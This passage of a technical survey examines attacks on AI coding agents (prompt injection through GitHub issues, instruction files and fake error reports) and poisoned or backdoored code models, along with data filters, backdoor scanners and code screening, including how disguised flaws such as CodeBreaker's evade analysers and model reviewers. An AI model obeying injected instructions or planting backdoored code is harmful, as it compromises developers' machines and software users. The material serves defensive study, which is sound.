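At least one attempt has also targeted a programmer's own machine. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), a news summary by the anoni.net community, reports that in October the security company Forever Security described an instruction file in a Downloads folder that was meant to make Codex install a malicious package.

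### Demonstrations and ordinary software flaws

Most of the other publicised cases are demonstrations, which show that an attack is possible but do not add to the count of victims. The 2025 work that Nakibly and Babo cite includes attacks by researchers through rule files, issues and pull requests, one of which exposed private repositories.

The most serious recent example concerns OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Worty and Madder (2026), in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, started with an injection against the bot that labels Codex's issues. They combined it with several ordinary flaws to gain control over what OpenAI could publish as its official Codex package, which programmers download millions of times a month. They disclosed the problem with OpenAI's permission. Two of the 43 attacks in the GitHub census had targeted Codex's triage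 agent in April, so outsiders had been trying this route for months. GPT-5.6 Luna carried out both attacks in the replay.

Microsoft found in a laboratory test that a malicious GitHub issue could expose a credential through Anthropic's Claude Code tool for GitHub. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it six days later.

A demonstration can sound like a mass attack when a company reports the number of possible victims. In *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, Muncaster (2026) describes how Tenet Security placed hostile instructions in fake error reports that agents then read. Tenet reports an 85% success rate, confirmation on more than 100 real-world targets and 2,388 exposed organisations. An organisation counts as exposed if an outsider could have submitted a fake report, whether or not a criminal had done so.

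Some attacks on coding agents don't rely on injected instructions, so they would work even if the model resisted every injection. In September 2026, *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) described eight flaws that let a repository's settings run commands in seven agents. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) described another flaw, in four agents, that let a plug-in's owner replace an approved version with malicious code. In October, a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension was in Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours, according to the anoni.net summary.

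The boundary between prompt injection and ordinary security weaknesses is blurred in practice, because the worst cases combine them. At Cline and in the Codex demonstration, injection alone could get an attacker only as far as a triage agent. To reach the publishing credentials, the attacker also had to exploit ordinary weaknesses in the projects' build systems, which the maintainers could have fixed without improving the model.

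### Missing reports of poisoned models

None of these accounts describes an attacker compromising a deployed code model through its training data, and there seems to be no confirmed public case. But the searches could not have found one, because they covered only instructions aimed at working agents. And the incident reports began with an intrusion that someone noticed.

The silence is informative only if people would probably have discovered and published a real case by now. Call that probability d. Leaving aside false reports, the lack of a report changes the odds that a case exists as follows:

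new odds = old odds × (1 − d)

If d is 10%, someone who thought there was a 20% chance that a poisoned model was in use should lower that estimate only to about 18%.

The value of d is probably low, because a backdoor is hard to notice without its trigger and makers of commercial models disclose little about their training data. A developer who discovered poison might also retrain the model quietly. A hostile GitHub issue is much easier to find, because the text usually stays online.

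The better reason to doubt that such cases are common is that, in the pretraining experiments, a reliable hostile command required far more planted text than a simple gibberish backdoor. Attackers who only want a project's credentials currently have quicker methods.

### How high success rates fit with rare attacks

A laboratory success rate applies to hostile items only, while the frequency on GitHub is the share of all items that are hostile. If an agent reads n items, a share f of them are attacks and each attack succeeds with probability s, then

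expected successful attacks = n × f × s

Take an agent that reads 10,000 issues. With one attack per 3.3 million items and the 66.5% success rate from the earlier test with malicious issues, the expected number is

10,000 × (1 / 3,300,000) × 0.665 ≈ 0.002

or one success for every 500 such agents. A high s and a tiny f can therefore both be correct.

The average f is a poor guide for a prominent project. Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent with more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, received four of the 43 attacks between March and August 2026. If a triage agent had an independent 19% chance of obeying each one, as GPT-5.6 Luna did on average, the chance of at least one success would be

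1 − 0.81⁴ ≈ 57%

The value of s also differs between laboratory tests and real attacks. Researchers often tune their attacks or disguise them as plausible requests. Many of the attacks on GitHub asked a triage agent to do things unrelated to sorting issues, which made them easier for a capable model to recognise. Attackers could close that gap by copying published methods. They may also try more often as agents gain access to more valuable systems, so the 2026 figures are no basis for assuming that attacks will stay rare.

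Frequency also doesn't measure the size of the damage. If an injection did start the Cline attack, a single success reached about 4,000 machines. A maintainer whose project publishes software to many users should give more weight to what its agents can access than to the average rate on GitHub. Maintainers can also search their own issues for hidden instructions with ipi-scan, the search tool Nakibly and Babo released.

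## Filtering training data and scanning models for backdoors

A developer searching for poisoned training data may have millions of files to check, and a planted file can consist entirely of working code. This makes the search harder than looking for hidden instructions in a project's issues, where a maintainer knows roughly what an attack looks like and can read every suspicious item. The developer can choose sources and filter the data before training, then test the finished model.

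### Choosing sources and removing duplicates

The first defence is to keep an attacker's files out of the training data. A developer can take code only from projects with known owners, use a fixed version of every dataset and store a hash of each approved file. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file is altered, so the developer will notice if an attacker later replaces an approved file, for instance by buying an expired web address. Hashes don't protect against files that were already malicious when the developer approved them.

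Controlling sources has no detection rate in the usual sense, because the developer judges the publisher rather than the code. Attackers can mislead the developer by inflating a repository's popularity, as Yan and colleagues warn.

The next step is to remove near-duplicates. One common method breaks each file into short overlapping runs of tokens and compares the two sets of runs, A and B:

similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

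A duplicate filter can compare two files by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of runs of text that both files contain divided by the number that occur in either. If the similarity exceeds a chosen threshold, the developer keeps only one of the files. A good filter might have cut the 160 files that Aghakhani and colleagues planted to about ten, but it would remove far fewer if an attacker wrote each file separately.

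### Static analysis of training code

A developer can also run a static analyser over the training code and discard whatever it flags. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested the analyser Semgrep on 1,200 training examples, each pairing an English description with Python code. The poisoned examples had normal descriptions and no trigger, but their code was a vulnerable version of the original.

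| Poisoned examples | Caught | Missed | Secure examples wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to catch | none to miss | 91 of 1,200 (7.6%) |
| 60 | 35 (58%) | 25 | 80 of 1,140 (7.0%) |
| 120 | 73 (61%) | 47 | 62 of 1,080 (5.7%) |
| 240 | 149 (62%) | 91 | 38 of 960 (4.0%) |

Semgrep caught about 60% of the poison at every level. Its false alarms fell from 91 to 38, apparently because vulnerable examples replaced secure ones that it had flagged. If so, the 240 secure examples that were replaced had caused 53 false alarms, a rate of 22%, compared with 4% for the rest. Most of Semgrep's false alarms therefore come from code that does something sensitive. A developer who deletes everything it flags will lose many of the examples that teach a model to do such things safely.

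That test used undisguised poison. CodeBreaker, one of the attacks that Yan and colleagues studied, rewrites vulnerable code so that static analysers and GPT-4 overlook it. Yan and colleagues generated 300 disguised samples covering 15 types of flaw and asked language models to report any vulnerabilities. GPT-4 found 36% of the samples disguised against static analysers and 12% of those disguised against GPT-4 itself. GPT-5 mini found 94.7% of each group. But every sample was vulnerable, so the test could not measure false positives. Attackers can also use newer models. When they had GPT-5 disguise a piece of vulnerable code, Yan and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol reported no vulnerability in it.

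Static analysis can also miss poison that isn't meant to insert vulnerabilities. *Train in Vain* (2026) reports that CodeQL raised identical alerts on clean and poisoned versions of 984 Java samples, flagging 4.3% of each. The poison was meant to deter people from training on a dataset without permission and left the code's function unchanged, so it probably added no vulnerabilities for CodeQL to find.

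### Detecting odd samples

Statistical filters look for samples that differ from the rest, so the developer doesn't have to know what the poison does. Two of the best-known methods come from image recognition, and both need a model already trained on the suspect data.

The first, spectral signatures, uses the list of numbers r(x) with which the model represents a sample x internally. It finds the direction v in which these lists vary most, then scores each sample by its distance from the average r̄ along that direction:

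score(x) = ((r(x) − r̄) · v)²

The developer discards the samples with the highest scores. A later version for code uses several directions, because code varies in more ways than images do. The second method, activation clustering, records the activity in the model's last hidden layer, compresses it and sorts the samples into two groups. If poisoned samples affect the model differently from clean ones, they should end up in the same group.

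Improta tested both on the same poisoned examples with three small code models, and compared the results using the F1 score. This combines precision (how much of what the filter flags is poison) and recall (how much of the poison it flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On a scale where a perfect filter scores 1, Semgrep scored 0.40 with 5% of the data poisoned and 0.70 with 20%. Spectral signatures scored at most 0.34 and activation clustering at most 0.40, both with 20% of the data poisoned.

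Spectral signatures did no better than chance at catching poisoned samples for two of the three models. The method flagged roughly a tenth of the data in most tests, including the one with no poison, and flagging a random tenth would catch about 10% of the poisoned samples. Spectral signatures caught 21% to 28% with CodeT5+, but only 6% to 12% with AST-T5 and 2% to 10% with CodeBERT. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), a study of poisoned general text in which the attack survived data filters, compares the filters with deleting a random 10% of samples. Other tests of filters should include the same comparison.

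Activation clustering also wrongly flagged between 1% and 61% of clean samples, depending on the model and clustering method. Improta used one small dataset and models of at most about 220 million parameters, and other settings might have given better results. But the poison lacked the trigger that usually makes poisoned samples stand out.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, had much better results against poison that does contain a trigger. Their filter, KillBadCode, relies on the fact that most code is repetitive and an inserted trigger makes it less predictable. It works in four steps:

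1. Train a very simple language model, which predicts each token from the three before it, on a small set of trusted code.
2. Delete each token in the suspect data in turn, and measure whether the remaining code becomes easier to predict.
3. Add up these improvements for each token over the whole dataset. A harmless token can look odd in one file, but a trigger looks odd in many.
4. Treat the tokens with the highest totals as triggers, and discard every sample that contains them.

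Tests of KillBadCode, a filter for poisoned training data, covered five kinds of poisoning and four tasks: finding defects, recognising duplicated code, searching for code and repairing it. With 1% of the data poisoned, KillBadCode caught every poisoned sample and wrongly flagged an average of 8.3% of the clean ones, so about one flagged sample in nine was poisoned. Cleaning the data for the defect task cut the attack success rate from 99.2% to 33.5%, close to the 30.8% that a clean model reached through ordinary errors.

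Using a larger language model made the filter worse. On one dataset, the filter wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean samples and took 20 minutes with the simple model, compared with 92.9% and over 21 hours with CodeLlama. Sun, Chen and colleagues explain that a large model uses much more of the surrounding code, so it rates one strange token as less unlikely.

KillBadCode's perfect recall probably won't carry over to other kinds of poison. All five attacks in the tests inserted or renamed tokens, while Improta's poisoned examples contained no special token. None of the four tasks was code completion. KillBadCode also selects a fixed number of suspicious tokens, so it would discard some samples even from a clean dataset.

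Training a classifier to recognise poisoned code may not work either. *Train in Vain* describes a classifier trained on 100,000 examples, half of them poisoned. Attempts to make it catch more poisoned code also made it flag clean code, with a false positive rate of up to 100%.

### How much poison a filter leaves

Even an excellent filter has trouble when poison is very rare. Suppose an attacker has planted 250 files among 100 million, and a filter catches 99% of poisoned files and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

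poisoned files flagged = 250 × 0.99 ≈ 248

harmless files flagged = 99,999,750 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000,000

About one flagged file in 4,000 is poisoned. Checking all the flagged files at a minute each would take around 16,700 hours, or eight years of full-time work, and a reviewer could easily miss a planted flaw in that time. Discarding every flagged file is more practical. This removes 1% of the data and leaves two or three poisoned files.

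The table applies other rates to the same 100 million files. The last two rows assume that Semgrep and KillBadCode would perform as they did in the small tests, which is doubtful.

| Filter | Poison caught | Harmless files flagged | Poisoned files left | Harmless files lost | Poisoned share of flagged files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 99% | 1% | 2 or 3 | 1 million | 1 in 4,000 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 1% | 125 | 1 million | 1 in 8,000 |
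| Semgrep | 58% | 7.6% | 104 | 7.6 million | 1 in 52,000 |
| KillBadCode | 100% | 8.3% | 0 | 8.3 million | 1 in 33,000 |

The mediocre filter leaves 125 files, between the 100 documents that failed and the 250 that succeeded in the gibberish experiment, so nobody could say whether it had stopped the attack. An attacker can also plant more. If a filter catches a share c of the poison, the number the attacker needs to plant for 250 to survive is

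250 / (1 − c)

An attacker would have to plant 500 poisoned files to beat the mediocre filter and 25,000 to beat the excellent one. The excellent filter makes the attack 100 times as much work as it would be with no filter, but 25,000 files are still only 0.025% of the collection.

These catch rates are averages over many different attacks. Files from one attacker tend to resemble one another, so a filter may catch nearly all of them or almost none. The average is therefore a poor guide to how many files from a single attack will get through.

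Whether filtering works also depends on the attacker's goal. Hu and colleagues used 500,000 poisoned documents to plant a hostile command that worked reliably. A filter that removed 99% of them would leave about 5,000, and no published result shows whether that would be enough with the same ordinary trigger.

### Scanning a code model for a named flaw

The buyer of a finished model usually can't see its training data and doesn't know what trigger to try. BAIT, a 2025 scanner for general language models, looks for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. Given the first token of that output, a backdoored model will often produce the rest without the trigger. BAIT appends one token to several ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues all of them the same way, then repeats this for other tokens in the vocabulary.

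Yan and colleagues found two reasons why BAIT works poorly on code. Harmless code is repetitive, so a model that has started a list of months will finish it the same way after any prompt, which causes a false alarm. A poisoned model may also write the same flaw with different file and variable names each time, and BAIT then fails to detect the repetition. Even when the researchers gave BAIT the correct first token, it recovered the planted code from only 36 of 84 poisoned models (42.9%).

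Their own scanner, CodeScan, looks for the same vulnerable structure across many answers, even if the wording differs:

1. The defender names a type of flaw and supplies 20 ordinary prompts, each ending just before a point where the flaw could occur.
2. CodeScan adds a candidate token to every prompt and collects the model's 20 continuations.
3. It converts each line into a syntax tree, which represents the grammatical structure of the code, and replaces names and values with placeholders. Two lines that differ only in a file name then match.
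4. It groups the continuations by structure, line by line, and keeps any group that clearly outnumbers the others.
5. A language model, GPT-5 mini, judges whether the code in that group contains the named flaw. If it does, CodeScan reports the model as poisoned and outputs the code. If not, it tries another token.

When no group clearly leads in step 4, CodeScan measures how evenly the continuations are spread. With a share pᵢ in group i, it calculates the entropy

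H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and stops following that set of continuations if H is above 85% of its maximum, because the answers then have too little in common.

The evaluation covered 117 models: 84 poisoned and 27 clean models with 7 billion parameters, and six larger poisoned models with up to 34 billion. The researchers used four published attacks, with and without triggers, and three types of flaw: cross-site scripting, disabling the check of a website's security certificate, and accepting network connections from anywhere. A detection counted as correct only if the recovered code contained the planted flaw. The table gives averages for the 7-billion-parameter models.

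| Scanner | F1 on poisoned models | Clean models wrongly flagged | Time per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScan | 0.98 | 7.4% | 58 minutes |
| BAIT | 0.17 | 70.4% | 4.5 hours |
| BAIT with the vulnerability check added | 0.31 | 0% | 5.3 hours |
| Vulnerability check alone | 0.96 | 11.1% | 2.9 hours |

CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models, though it recovered the wrong code from three of them, and it also detected all six larger ones. The vulnerability check alone did almost as well, which suggests that GPT-5 mini accounts for much of CodeScan's accuracy and that comparing structures mainly saves time. The researchers gave the other three methods the correct first token if time ran out, so the 0.96 is probably too high.

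The F1 score of 0.98 leaves out false alarms on clean models. CodeScan flagged two of the 27 clean models, and the confidence interval for that rate runs from 2% to 23%. At that rate, if one model in 1,000 on a public site were poisoned, only about one in 75 flagged models would be poisoned. These false alarms are easier to deal with than a million flagged files, because CodeScan outputs the suspicious code for a person to check.

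False alarms are likely because clean models also write vulnerable code. For the network flaw, clean models produced one pattern so often that Yan and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to ignore it. Someone scanning for a different flaw might need a similar exception, and would have to test clean models first to find it.

The main limit is that the defender must choose in advance which vulnerability classes to scan for. A model that passes scans for three flaws may have a backdoor for a fourth. The method also worked on two other flaws, path traversal and unsafe loading of stored data, detecting the backdoors in all six models tested. But each flaw needs its own prompts and a separate 58-minute scan, so checking one model for 25 flaws would take about a day.

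Yan and colleagues also tried to defeat CodeScan. In tests on one model family and one flaw, using less poison didn't help the attacker, because CodeScan could recover the planted code before the attack had become reliable. When a model had learned three versions of the same flaw, CodeScan recovered two and missed the third, which rarely appeared even with the trigger.

CodeScan's test on code disguised by GPT-5 is less reassuring than the paper's main text implies. GPT-5 mini failed to detect the flaw, so the researchers supplied the correct first token and inspected the output themselves. An ordinary automatic scan would probably have missed the flaw. CodeScan also looks for flaws in completed code, so its results don't cover an agent that has learned to run a hostile command.

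### Searching a model's files for a trigger

Microsoft has tested a scanner that tries to recover a backdoor's trigger, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). It relies on the observation that a backdoored model memorises its poisoned examples unusually well. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and collects 510 outputs using different settings. Many of these are near copies of training examples, and the scanner picks out strings that recur across them.

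It then adds each candidate string to ordinary prompts and calculates a suspicion score, in which lower means more suspicious:

score = γA + δE + ζD

A is how much attention the model pays to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. In a backdoored model, A is often low for the real trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the other text. E is the entropy of the output, which falls when a trigger forces one response. D is how likely the model's normal answer remains. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part. The scanner then checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour.

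| Planted behaviour | Backdoored models detected | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed, repeated sentence | 36 of 41 (88%) | 0 of 13 |
| Insecure code | 5 of 6 (83%) | not stated separately |

The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false positive rate could still be as high as 25%. It caught five of the six models backdoored to write insecure code, but that sample is also small, and the confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 44% to 97%. In one of the five, it found a string that did not resemble the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Such a string is enough to expose a backdoored model, and the result fits a wider finding that parts of a trigger often activate the backdoor too.

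BAIT did better on models with a fixed output than on code, detecting 43% to 92% of them depending on the model family. Microsoft's scanner detected 67% to 100% of the fixed-output models in the same families.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say their scanner needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour. This is true of the search, but the last step needs a way to measure that behaviour. One test measured repeated text and the other used CodeQL to count vulnerabilities, so a developer worried about hostile commands would need a measure that detects those. The scanner also needs the model's files, so customers of a closed model can't use it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends it as one component of a wider defence and warns that it works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

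The scanner depends on the model revealing its poisoned examples, which it may not do. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests that assumption on a backdoor triggered by a theme instead of a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. The researchers used plain sampling, so this is evidence against the assumption more than against the complete scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues found that a different method for triggers based on meaning worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

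Attackers can also change a model's weights directly. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes backdoors made by small edits after training, which no data filter could catch. Such edits might leave no memorised examples for Microsoft's scanner to extract. The paper's own detector, Neural Sentinel, compares weights, searches for triggers, and checks the model's activity and output. CodeScan detected one edited model, a version of CodeLlama.

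It may be possible to find a trigger without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, calculated a statistic from the weights of two small language models and identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. An adaptive attacker defeated the rule for choosing the top candidate. In all eight of the attacker's models, the trigger still ranked first somewhere in the network, but a defender would not know where to look.

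### Tests on larger models

The largest systematic test is *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), which covers about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean version of the model to compare it with. The behaviours tested include answering harmful requests and writing negatively about a person, but not writing insecure code.

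Three methods that search for a trigger mathematically never found one. They found text that made the models misbehave but would also work on many models without a backdoor. A much simpler method tested about 24,000 candidate triggers on about 150 prompts each and ranked them by attack success rate. It recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective.

That success is partly built into the test, because Hughes and colleagues had put the real trigger among the candidates. A defender can try every single token, which takes about 3.6 million outputs at this scale:

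24,000 × 150 = 3,600,000

Trying every pair of tokens would take 86 billion attempts. The look-up therefore shows that a defender could recognise a trigger after trying it, but does not show that they could find a longer one. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably reveals every backdoor. They add that a model deserves suspicion when many different inputs can make it misbehave, even if nobody finds the trigger.

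One public contest used models closer in size to commercial ones. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by zxsimon, reports that the trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion parameters, and challenged the public to find them. Participants had the full weights and could inspect the models' internal activity. An automated assistant ran random conversations for zxsimon's team, but this was one of the approaches that didn't work well. Participants knew that every model had a backdoor, so the contest could not measure false alarms.

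The tests of data filters are much further from industrial scale. The largest dataset used to test KillBadCode had about 252,000 training examples, while one stage of GLM-5's training used 10 million pairs of issues and pull requests. Even if a filter's false positive rate stayed the same on a larger collection, the poisoned share could be thousands of times smaller, and nearly everything the filter flagged would then be harmless.

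A developer who suspects a backdoor but can't find it is safer rejecting the model than trying to remove the backdoor. Clean fine-tuning and BEEAR left the formatting backdoor in *Poison with Style* mostly working.

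## Screening generated code for vulnerabilities

A company that can't inspect a model's training data or find its backdoors can still check the code the model writes, even if the model is closed. An SQL injection flaw is equally dangerous whether it comes from a poisoned model, a hostile file in the context or an ordinary mistake, and the same screening rule may catch it in all three cases. Screening is also useful when there is no attack, because code models write many flaws by mistake.

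Screening finished code does not stop an agent from running a hostile command.

### How each kind of reviewer works

Static analysers check code against written rules. Bandit parses a Python program and looks for risky calls, Semgrep matches patterns in the source, and CodeQL builds a database from the code and traces how data moves through it, for instance from a web form to an SQL command. These tools take few resources to run, but each can find only what its rules describe. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) reports that CodeQL covered only some of the 25 flaw types the study set out to check. Analysers also tend to miss flaws that depend on a program's purpose, such as a page that displays invoices without checking who is asking for them, where no single line looks suspicious.

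A language model can read the surrounding files and find the missing check. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, tested this on confirmed vulnerabilities from Airbnb's code, many of them authorisation flaws. GPT-5.5 found 57% of the flaws when it reviewed the 40 pull requests that had introduced them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 69% when it searched the code as it stood just before each of 49 fixes. The confidence intervals are about 25 to 30 points wide, and the researchers had tuned GPT-5.5's instructions without setting aside test cases. Unlike analysers, model reviewers can change their verdicts with the prompt and the context, as *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) points out. They also judge the code without running it.

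Security tests run the code, but they miss any flaw that nobody wrote an attack for. They can also pass a program that doesn't work, because an attack can't succeed against a server that never starts.

Human reviewers can look for any kind of flaw, but they disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026), two experienced engineers labelled 50 AI-written programs as secure or insecure and agreed on 33. One called 30 programs secure and the other 17. By contrast, in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026), two reviewers checked each program for one named type of flaw and agreed almost perfectly. Reviewers are therefore likely to be more consistent when they check for a specific type of flaw, but they may overlook others.

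### What analysers catch in AI-written code

Firouzi and Ghafari compared the results of CodeQL and Semgrep with human labels on 1,080 Python samples from GPT-4o. In November 2026, Lunghi and colleagues compared the results of Semgrep and Bandit with independent checks on working programs from three newer benchmarks and three open models. The checks were security tests for SecEvalPlus, live attacks for BaxBench and assessments by a language model for RiskyPy.

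| Code tested | Analyser | Share of programs that were vulnerable | Recall (vulnerable programs flagged) | Precision (flagged programs that were vulnerable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o samples | CodeQL | 39% | 34% | 67% |
| GPT-4o samples | Semgrep | 39% | 54% | 52% |
| SecEvalPlus | Semgrep and Bandit | 62% to 87% | 4% to 6% | 75% to 83% |
| BaxBench | Semgrep and Bandit | 41% to 67% | 32% to 88% | 39% to 70% |
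| RiskyPy | Semgrep and Bandit | 46% to 58% | 80% to 94% | 48% to 61% |

Recall runs from 4% to 94% mainly because the tasks differ. RiskyPy includes only tasks for which Bandit or Semgrep had flagged a model's solution, so high recall was almost guaranteed. Many SecEvalPlus tasks involve flaws with no recognisable pattern. On BaxBench, recall was 88% for a model that produced only 12 working programs, and 32% and 42% for the other two models.

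An alert is informative only if flagged programs are vulnerable more often than programs in general. On RiskyPy the difference was only a few percentage points, because the analysers flagged most of the secure programs too. CodeQL's alerts were much more informative on the GPT-4o samples, where 67% of flagged programs were vulnerable, compared with 39% of all programs.

Running a second analyser helps less than its own recall suggests. If CodeQL and Semgrep missed flaws independently, together they would catch

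1 − (1 − 0.34) × (1 − 0.54) ≈ 70%

of them. But Firouzi and Ghafari found that both tools caught the same 30%, so the combined figure is 34 + 54 − 30 = 58%, only four points above Semgrep alone.

A language model may find flaws that static analysis tools miss. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) ran two such tools, Bandit and Semgrep, on 1,355 Python samples, many of them written by language models or designed to be unsafe. The tools found nothing in 654 samples. A small model, GPT-5.4 nano, then suggested possible flaws in 235 of these and tried to exploit them. It fully or partially succeeded in 95, about one in seven of the samples in which the tools had found nothing. Neither tool had flagged certain common flaws, such as predictable random numbers and weak protection of stored passwords. The true share of exploitable samples could be higher, because the model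 attacked only flaws it had suggested, or lower, because it also judged whether its own attacks had succeeded.

### What model reviewers catch

In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested model reviewers on accidental flaws in existing software. They collected 265 changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into large C, C++ and Rust projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The projects had accepted all of these changes, so their own reviewers had presumably missed the flaws.

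Eight models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 each found about three in four, and all eight models missed 23 flaws. In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. A programmer who trusted such a report might repair the wrong thing. Claude Opus 5.5 also judged the reports and could have favoured its own, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with 96.9% of its verdicts.

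Adding security software around a model didn't reliably help. OpenAI's Codex Security plug-in lowered recall by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code software raised recall by 7.7 points on the tasks it completed, at a higher cost.

When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents recognised flaws in 69.9% of cases, the closest comparable figure for AI-written code. None of these studies tests both the leading models and the analysers on the same AI-written code, so their recall figures don't show which is better.

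### CodeBreaker and disguised flaws

An attacker who expects screening can choose flaws that pass it. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CodeBreaker, an attack that plants disguised vulnerable code in fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model then reproduces the disguised code when triggered.

The main experiment planted a cross-site scripting flaw and collected 400 suggestions for each setting, ten for each of 40 prompts. With a text trigger, a version disguised to evade GPT-4 produced the flaw in up to 185 suggestions (46%). The highest count in any setting was 197 (49%), for a version disguised to evade ChatGPT's web interface. Most of the flawed code worked. Without a trigger, the text-trigger versions produced the flaw in less than 1% of suggestions, but the rate reached 20% in one version triggered by a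 line of code, high enough that ordinary testing could have revealed the flaw.

Whether the analysers and GPT-4 detected a flaw depended on whether it was disguised in the suggested code. They caught every insecure suggestion from the older, undisguised attack and from Covert and TrojanPuzzle, which hide the flaw only in the training data.

The researchers then disguised 15 types of flaw and measured how often each detector missed them:

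| Detector | Disguised samples missed, on average | Range across flaw types |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, Bandit and Snyk Code | 100% | 100% |
| SonarCloud | 99% | 94% to 100% |
| CodeQL | 94% | 62% to 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 97% | 80% to 100% |
| GPT-4 | 86% | 40% to 100% |

The 100% in the top row was guaranteed, because the researchers kept only samples that those three analysers had missed. The researchers did not use CodeQL or SonarCloud to select samples, so those two tools give a fairer test. The language models were tested on more heavily disguised code, with ten trials per flaw. GPT-4 also wrongly flagged 33 of 40 harmless snippets that used operations found in the disguised code.

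Newer models are much better at detecting vulnerabilities disguised this way. GPT-5 mini caught nearly all the CodeBreaker samples in the 2026 test by Yan and colleagues, while GPT-4 missed most of them. But GPT-5.6 Sol missed a flaw that GPT-5 had disguised, so attackers may also benefit from better models.

### CodeShield's published and observed recall

CodeShield, a filter from Meta, checks a model's code before the user receives it. A quick scan flags suspicious code for a closer examination, which takes about 300 milliseconds. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reports a precision of 96% and a recall of 79% for the filter's static analyser, based on 50 hand-labelled completions per programming language. The completions came from Meta's own test cases, which may resemble the flaws that Meta wrote rules for. Meta also warns that the filter may miss some insecure practices.

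CodeShield caught 74.1% of the command injection flaws that the model wrote when Tran and colleagues' formatting backdoor was triggered, and none of the flaws in three other classes. It did equally badly on flaws that the backdoored model wrote without the trigger, catching 73.8% of the command injection flaws and again none of the others. Tran and colleagues present the first result as evidence of the attack's stealth, but it is more likely that CodeShield's rules don't cover the flaws it missed in the form the model wrote them.

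CodeShield caught command injection at the same rate with and without the trigger. This also supports the main argument for screening, that it can detect a flaw regardless of its cause.

### Flaws remaining per 1,000 suggestions

Suppose a share v of a model's suggestions are vulnerable and a scanner has recall r. Out of 1,000 suggestions, the number of flawed ones that still reach the codebase is

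1,000 × v × (1 − r)

Tran and colleagues measured a rate v of 3.4% for poor input checking in real scripts with the original model, and 90.9% with the poisoned model when its trigger was present. The table combines these rates with recall figures from the other studies.

| Recall | Where the figure comes from | Flaws remaining, original model | Flaws remaining, poisoned model with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
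| 0% | No scanner | 34 | 909 |
| 5% | Semgrep and Bandit on SecEvalPlus | 32 | 864 |
| 54% | Semgrep on GPT-4o samples | 16 | 418 |
| 79% | Meta's figure for CodeShield | 7 | 191 |
| 94% | Semgrep and Bandit at their best, on RiskyPy | 2 | 55 |

Even the best scanner in the table leaves 55 flaws under attack, more than the original model would produce with no scanner. A scanner would need a recall above 96% to bring the number of flaws down to the original model's level.

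These numbers depend on several assumptions:

- The attacker doesn't choose flaws that the scanner misses. This matters most, and CodeBreaker shows that it can fail. An attacker who found a flaw the scanner never catches would get all 909 into the codebase, while the scanner went on catching ordinary mistakes. CodeShield caught none of the input-checking flaws in the test by Tran and colleagues, so its row would also read 34 and 909.
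- Recall measured on other code applies to these scripts, and CodeQL, which supplied the values of v, was right about which completions were vulnerable.
- Every suggestion involves a task where the flaw can occur, and every prompt to the poisoned model contains the trigger. On randomly chosen scripts, the rates were only 0.3% and 46.8%. With a recall of 54%, about 1 and 215 flaws would remain.
- Programmers accept everything the scanner passes, and they discard or correctly repair everything it flags.

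False alarms make the last assumption doubtful. By Firouzi and Ghafari's figures, Semgrep wrongly flagged about 32% of secure samples. At that rate, it would raise about 308 false alarms on the original model's 1,000 suggestions while finding 18 real flaws. A programmer who checked a few dozen of these alerts might well stop reading them.

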